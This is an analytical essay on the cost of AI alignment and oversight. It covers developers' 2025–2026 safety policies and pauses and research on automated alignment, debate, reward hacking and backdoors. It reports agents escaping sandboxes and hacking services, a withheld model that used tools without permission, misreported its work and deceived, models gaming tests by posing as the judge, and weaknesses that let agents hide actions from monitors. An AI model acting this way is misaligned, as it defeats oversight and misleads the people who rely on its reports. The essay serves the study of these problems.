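The policy makes an exception if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarized this as "we may adjust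 our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unguarded system raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is a good argument about misuse, because an attacker who is refused by one model will use an equally capable model that doesn't refuse.

The argument is much weaker for a model that does harm on its own. Suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4%. If one company's safeguards cut its own risk to 0.2%, that chance falls to about 2.2%, even if the other company changes nothing. The *Preparedness Framework* covers both kinds of danger, but the exception does not distinguish between them.

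OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival is also weaker than it looks, because the company's minimum standard then depends on the least careful developer with a comparable system.

OpenAI promised to announce any use of the exception, and its two main announcements about safeguards in August and September 2026 describe stricter requirements. The clause therefore shows that OpenAI expected competition to make safeguards hard to keep, but not that it dropped any.

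### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI reports that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

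Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced this with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Christiano had made almost the same argument in 2017, when he warned that the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepted the largest risk.

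In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation in the conditional forecast. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team that can see its rivals' progress likewise takes only the precautions its lead allows.

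When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said it had introduced its existing safeguards, including the classifiers that screen for help with biological and chemical weapons, "at reasonable costs", but did not expect this to remain true at higher levels. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This case supports the forecast better than any other, because Anthropic kept the affordable measures and gave up its unconditional promise to take the expensive ones, and its managers named competition as a reason.

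Anthropic had not yet faced the choice it was preparing for, however, so it withdrew a promise about future safeguards rather than safeguards it was already paying for. Competition was only one of its reasons, along with slow government action and tests that often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company, however much it spent. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a policy research organization, that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". If a safeguard is impossible, a developer's decision not to promise it doesn't show whether the developer would pay for one that is possible but expensive.

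Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the point of the policy. A company that weakened its standards without announcing it would have been harder to catch. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

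### The pauses of 2026

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

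OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost.

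A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. OpenAI's new monitoring may be a larger burden in the long run, because it continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use to produce their outputs, twice the overhead that Leike thought might be prohibitive for a product. The 20% applies only to monitored work, so if that work makes up half of a company's computation, the total rises by 10%. OpenAI limits the overhead much as Christiano proposed, using detectors that need little computation to check every token and passing only the suspicious cases to investigators that need more.

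According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. That run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did little to delay the current one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported its release on 3 September. Other safety work did delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI always meant to release the model eventually.

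Anthropic also slowed down after its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company loses less ground by pausing when its rival has paused too.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalized the behavior. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that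 OpenAI would restart only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about a week after announcing the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes. The pause may have been short because the problems were easy to fix, or because OpenAI restarted before fixing all of them.

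### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist through obstacles. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did not stay reliably enough within the limits of its authorization (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). It had tried to use a tool or service without permission, and there were problems with how it reported its work to the user. s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

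Here a gain in capability seems to have come with a loss of alignment, and OpenAI gave up the gain. But it had other models to sell. On 29 September, it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price, and GPT-6 Astra remained on sale. The wider training pause was still in force, so it evidently did not stop OpenAI from launching products. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore cost OpenAI only the extra revenue that model would have earned over these two.

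The delay was also fairly short. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on the intended date in October. Origo reported that OpenAI might use the base of the withheld model for further training. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, the company lost some time and had to pay for retraining, but most of its spending on the withheld model was not wasted.

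InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the successor was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning it could speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. So the company was still releasing increasingly dangerous models, although it had refused to release one that failed its tests.

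Rivals did not visibly pull ahead during the delay. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and three Google models between 10 and 18 November. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale at the same price as Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's results put it 5.5 points ahead on a test of professional tasks, at about a twentieth of the cost. These are the seller's figures, and they don't show how many customers OpenAI lost while it waited, but the delay evidently did not leave the company unable to compete.

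### Why they paid

One explanation is that the companies were willing to make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI accepted drawbacks for its customers as well as for itself, warning in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. As far as the public record shows, no regulator had ordered the pauses. OpenAI says its safety policy includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

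Fear of liability could have produced much of the same behavior. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, investigations and new laws, and the Los Angeles Times reported that lawmakers were already pressing developers to slow down. The pauses came after real incidents, not after warnings alone, which supports this explanation. But the incidents also gave the companies new evidence of danger, and a developer with purely ethical motives would have responded to that too.

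To the extent that developers paused because of liability, the forecast does not fully apply, because the law was enforcing some safety even without a rule about AI training. Part of the expense was also not an alignment tax, since a developer with no interest in alignment would still have to stop its agents from hacking other companies.

OpenAI was able to wait, more likely because the delays were short and Anthropic was also slowing down than because OpenAI had a large lead. In November, three companies launched competing flagships within ten days, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut their top model's price by 20%, to the same level. A company far ahead would have had less need to match a rival's price.

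The remaining explanation is that an unsafe agent is a poor product. A business can't safely give its passwords and files to an agent that ignores instructions and misreports what it has done. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", so the company was already using alignment to sell its models. Releasing a less honest successor a few weeks later would have damaged that claim. If this was the main reason, the case resembles InstructGPT's, where the same decision served both alignment and sales.

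That explanation fits the withheld model well but the training pauses poorly, because customers don't buy training runs. Liability explains the pauses better, but it explains less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI judged by its own internal tests. Probably no single motive explains all of these decisions. The withheld model is the best evidence that OpenAI would give up capability for alignment, particularly because customers may not notice false reports of completed work.

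| Case | Cost to the developer | What rivals were doing | Outcome | Bearing on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception, April 2025 | None yet | The exception applies only if one has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | No announced use | Weak support |
| Anthropic's pledge, February 2026 | Potentially long pauses, none of them yet due | Anthropic expected that some might go ahead without strong safeguards | Promise now depends on competitors | Fairly strong support |
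| OpenAI's summer pauses | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run, and continuing monitoring | Anthropic also paused some work | Large run restarted on 28 August | Weak evidence against |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of higher-risk training | OpenAI also paused some work | New flagship in November | Weak evidence against |
| OpenAI's September pause | About a week of training, and one abandoned model | Google was about to launch a Gemini 4 model | Training resumed on 1 October | Weak evidence against |
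| GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to seven weeks without a new flagship | Anthropic and Google released new models before its successor | Successor on 17 November | Moderate evidence against |

The forecast is about measures that stay expensive, and these delays lasted weeks, so it is consistent with a company waiting two weeks after a scandal. It would be much harder to reconcile with a company withholding its best model for a year while careless rivals took its customers, but no frontier developer has done that yet. Anthropic's policy is evidence only of how the company intends to handle a pause that long, and the 2026 pauses show how developers acted under much lighter pressure.

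### Attempts to share the cost

Christiano expected that a costly method would need an agreement among developers. In September 2026 industry leaders began to ask for something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also called for coordination.

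Evaluators cost far less than a long pause, but they could make one easier to agree on. Anthropic's policy already promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are being careful, and somebody has to supply that evidence. An invented example shows how much it might matter. Suppose that a delay gains a company 3 units overall if its rival also delays, because the world is safer and neither loses ground, but loses it 9 units if the rival goes ahead. If *p* is the probability that the rival will delay, waiting is worthwhile when

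$$3p - 9(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.75.$$

Two companies that both want to wait may therefore both go ahead if each is only 60% sure that the other will wait. An evaluator who could raise that confidence to 90% would change both decisions without reducing what either company would lose by waiting.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. These measures could help each company trust the others' claims about safety, but the accord does not require anyone to wait, and nobody can enforce it in court. In Christiano's terms it is a weak agreement, which might be enough for companies to adopt a safety method that costs 5% more, but not one that costs ten times as much.

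It also does not bind developers elsewhere. The Chinese company Alibaba, which did not sign, launched a new flagship model the day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump also told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

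## Whether cheap assistants tell us about more capable systems

Researchers have measured low alignment costs mostly in assistants whose answers people can check. People who expect alignment to stay cheap for more capable systems are extrapolating from these cases, usually for one or more of four reasons. Large models have lost less ability in assistant training than small ones. Much of the work costs about the same regardless of model size. Customers want systems that do what they ask. And AI systems have begun to do alignment research for a few dollars an hour. Each reason is at least partly true, so the extrapolation is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on conditions that may change as systems improve.

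### Size, fixed costs and willing customers

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the abilities of small models but did little or no harm to large ones. They measured this loss at whatever level of alignment the training reached, and the loss required to meet a fixed standard of alignment could follow a different trend. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed published results and found that the effect of model size depended on the fault. Larger models were better calibrated but more sycophantic, meaning quicker to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, were also hardest to remove from the largest models through safety training.

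Leike estimated that a model ten times larger would have taken about as much work to align as InstructGPT. This assumes that the same kind of labeler can do the same kind of comparison. A labeler can rank a few short answers in minutes. If each prompt instead set a long project that took an expert eight hours to assess, at \$150 an hour, reviewing one result for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about \$40 million. A frontier developer could afford that, since it is less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The price of expert labor therefore does little to undermine the extrapolation. It would be a bigger problem if experts still preferred the wrong answer after a full day of review.

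Customer demand also gives developers only a limited incentive to align their systems. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computation on running the base model. Customers will pay developers to solve the parts of alignment where they can see whether a system did what they asked. They won't pay for fixes to faults they can't see, and they see less of what a system does when it works alone for days. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to persist through obstacles, which customers presumably want, and then withheld it because it did not reliably stay within its authorization.

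### Alignment work by AI systems

The best evidence that AI can reduce the cost of alignment comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

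For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it. On each benchmark the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed,

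$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to full honesty. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, so they largely controlled for the usual loss of performance.

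Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The top method for every fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which human safety researchers proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, so five of them working for the full 48 hours would cost \$960, not counting the processors used for training. One human researcher cost \$1,200 for an eight-hour day.

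Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest between the agents and the human researchers was uneven. The agents learned from the scores of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers could not revise their proposals. Anthropic's most striking comparison is between the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the deception gap, and the average human proposal, which closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

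In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Anthropic described the new procedure as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual one. That ratio overstates the new procedure's advantage, because the usual one has to deal with far more than ten faults. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same audit that supplied the final figure.

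A monitoring model caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

Alignment work may be becoming very cheap, then, for faults that already have good tests. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to such faults. They titled their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but for the paper they dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". They did not check whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. If one trial took two days instead of half an hour, five agents could try only five methods in that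 time. They worry that alignment might then keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### When people cannot judge the work

A method can show no loss of performance in early systems but still hold back more capable ones. Christiano gives the example of a car that copies a human driver, including the driver's reaction time. An early system makes so many other mistakes that a test would find no loss from the slow reactions. At 100 kilometers an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about 8 meters before the car brakes, which would matter once rival systems could brake almost immediately.

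Human feedback may have a similar limit, set by what people can judge. Leike expected current techniques to fail at that limit. He wrote in 2022 that developers would need AI systems to help people evaluate hard tasks, and that the tools to do this well did not yet exist. Researchers have since begun to measure how well such help works.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether human judgment could improve on an AI's answers to questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Sending some questions to people, based on how confident the people and the model each were, raised this to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in finding those questions. When people saw the model's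 two most likely answers to questions it found difficult, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions, and they rarely caught the model's errors. The participants were not experts and GPT-5-mini was not a leading model. Experts might do better, but they would also have to check more capable systems.

Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to debate little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, on questions where guessing would get half right. When groups of judges voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy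 rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A developer who relied on such groups would have to pay several people for each decision and would still get about a third of the decisions wrong.

AI judges would be cheaper, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether debate is better than asking a good model. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), there was no known public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than free consultation with a frontier model. Carro and colleagues did find debate better than a single AI adviser, but their adviser had to argue for whichever answer it was assigned.

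Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or resist an opponent trying to get past it. They then used the results to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to win ten times out of eleven, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt. Every check in the chain has to succeed, so four checks that each succeed 85% of the time will all succeed only 52% of the time.

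The success rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger, but the effect of capability differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, whereas in the sabotage game, capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. How fast the cost of oversight grows may therefore depend on whether developers can turn the tasks they care about into something like a debate.

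### Cheating the reward

When a program checks a model's answers, the model can learn to pass the check without doing the job, because the program checks only what its programmer thought of. Researchers call this reward hacking. It matters because tasks with checkable answers seem to avoid the problem of human judgment, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits much of the recent progress in reasoning to reinforcement learning on program-checked answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Models cheat more on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, so the figure does not give the rate in normal work.

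Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how such behavior develops during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on difficult mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The rewards kept rising even after the model's accuracy peaked and began to fall. The model had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

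The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

It also made training take more compute. Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. They also had to limit the critic's length, because otherwise it soon won almost every time by being verbose. When they weakened the judge, the model learned to cheat faster, and a further round of debate made up for much of the loss. This is fairly direct evidence that a wider gap between judge and model requires more oversight.

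Some of this expense is not an alignment tax. Cheating lowered the model's accuracy, so even a developer who cared only about mathematics would pay to prevent it. The unaligned baseline would therefore include the cost. But this holds only if the developer notices the drop in accuracy. Without the answer key, Kenton and colleagues would have seen rising rewards and might well have chosen the cheaper method.

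In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned credit for each checklist item that an AI judge marked as satisfied. During training, the share of newly credited items that a stronger panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A more accurate judge reduced this problem but still credited some items that the panel rejected.

Making a model look aligned may therefore stay cheap even if actually aligning it becomes expensive. Canale planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. When the safety trainer knew the trigger, at most 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes. A developer who tested only for known faults would have found none and recorded a small cost.

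Audits help, but they can overstate the share of a model's faults that have been fixed. Suppose a developer has fixed 90 faults, 30 remain hidden, and an audit finds half of the hidden ones. Based on the audit, the developer has fixed 90 of 105 faults, or 86%, when the true figure is 90 of 120, or 75%. If hidden faults become harder to find as models improve, the audit-based figure can stay the same while the true figure falls.

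### Two cost curves that agree so far

An invented example shows why the existing measurements can't settle the matter. Let *C* be the cost of the unaligned baseline, and suppose that the extra cost of alignment follows one of two curves:

$$T_{\text{steady}}(C) = \sqrt{C}, \qquad T_{\text{turning}}(C) = \sqrt{C} + \frac{C^2}{10^8}.$$

The square root stands for ordinary assistant training. The added term in the turning curve stands for the cost of judging work that people can't easily evaluate. That cost is tiny at first and grows quickly. Researchers have measured only the first three sizes in the table.

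| Baseline cost | Steady curve: extra cost | As a share of the baseline | Turning curve: extra cost | As a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 31.6 | 3.2% | 31.6 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 (measured) | 100 | 1.00% | 101 | 1.01% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.32% | 416 | 0.42% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 11,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 0.03% | 1,003,162 | 10% |
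| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 100,010,000 | 100% |

The extra cost falls as a share of the baseline on both curves while the baseline grows a thousandfold, but only the steady curve meets Christiano's criterion that the share fall towards zero. On the turning curve, the share reaches its lowest point, about 0.41%, at a baseline cost of roughly 136,000, then rises. Researchers would have to know the extra cost to within 1% to tell the curves apart at the largest measured size. Even with a model ten times larger, the direction of the trend would not distinguish them, because the share would still have fallen on both.

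Canale proves a general version of this. He models the effort needed to hold one fault below a fixed rate as $aN^{\alpha}$, where *N* is model size and α sets the rate of growth. If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, the share of it spent on that fault falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. A developer has to correct many faults at once, so the total effort is a sum of such terms, and the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. The apparent exponent at any size is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each fault's share of the total effort at that size. On the turning curve, it is 0.51 at a baseline of 10,000, 0.86 at 100,000 and 1.86 at 1,000,000. A line fitted to small models will therefore underestimate the effort needed for large ones. The proof assumes that the effort for each fault adds to the total and keeps its own exponent. If some faults vanish in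 larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the effort.

Real measurements are much too rough to detect a turn early. Canale reanalyzed experiments on small language models trained to resist attacks, and estimated that the computation needed to push the attacks' success below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). In the example, fits to the three measured sizes would give exponents of 0.500 for the steady curve and 0.502 for the turning one, a difference far smaller than the width of that interval.

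Canale's own experiments used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions, so on average both became easier relative to size. But the slopes between neighboring sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models, as they would on a turning curve. The estimate for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to classify. The experiments used one training method per fault and questions with only two possible answers, and Canale does not claim that they apply to frontier assistants. He found no earlier work that measured this kind of effort directly.

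### Quantities to watch

Published figures could show whether assistant training's share of total training cost keeps falling at the sizes where people begin to lose the ability to check a model's work. No finite set of measurements can show that the share will fall to zero.

| Quantity | What researchers or developers have published | What would suggest a falling share |
|---|---|---|
| Training effort needed to hold a fault below a fixed rate | Canale: exponents between −0.05 and 0.89 on models of up to 72 billion parameters | The exponent stays below 1 among the largest models |
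| Extra computation for monitoring | OpenAI: about 20% of the computation that monitored models use to produce their outputs | The percentage falls with each generation and audits find no more missed behavior |
| Share of research computation that goes to safety | Anthropic: about 6% in one week of July 2026 | The share falls while outside reviewers find fewer gaps |
| A judge's reliability as training continues | Kenton and colleagues: it declines without a critic and lasts much longer with one | It holds steady for stronger models without extra rounds of debate |
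| Faults that testers find after someone else has planted them | Canale: a planted backdoor usually survived when its trigger was unknown | Testers find as many in larger models for the same effort |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap in research done by AI systems as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. It notes that a company that could provide oversight may still skip it to save money or time. A falling share of spending is good news only if this gap is not growing.

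Planted faults are especially useful because the testers' success rate is known. But they may be easier to find than natural faults, so a good result would give an upper limit on the share of natural faults the same testers would find.

### The best case on each side

Optimists can argue that AI models will help judge superhuman work. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models of one generation could judge the next, with the stronger model's arguments making up for the judge's weakness. They call their results a "positive update" on whether debate is feasible. One of them, Rohin Shah, had earlier given partial support to the case for expecting AI to be safe by default. Anthropic also thinks automated alignment training may be practical in the near term. Combined with Christiano's guess that developers would need to do nothing special about alignment, this makes a strong argument. Developers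 need reliable judgments to build capable systems, so they will pay for most of the oversight anyway, and better models will make it cheaper.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, make the best case for pessimism, and they don't assume that any AI is plotting against its developers. They consider research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic mistakes, such as deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about how a model will behave with real power. If developers train AI researchers to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones that people are least likely to catch. Later experiments expose mistakes of this kind in most sciences, but in alignment the correction may come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

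They also warn that combining studies can overstate the evidence for safety when the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten assume that the model can't recognize a test, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the risk that they are all wrong is at least 5%. Ten more studies with the same assumption would add cost without lowering that risk. AI researchers that share training data and parameters may be especially likely to share assumptions.

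These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning as a reason for choosing faults that public benchmarks can measure. Automated research could make those faults very cheap to fix while doing little about faults nobody knows how to test for. The dispute is over how much of the danger from more capable systems will come from the second kind, and whether AI overseers trained on problems with known answers will remain reliable on those without.
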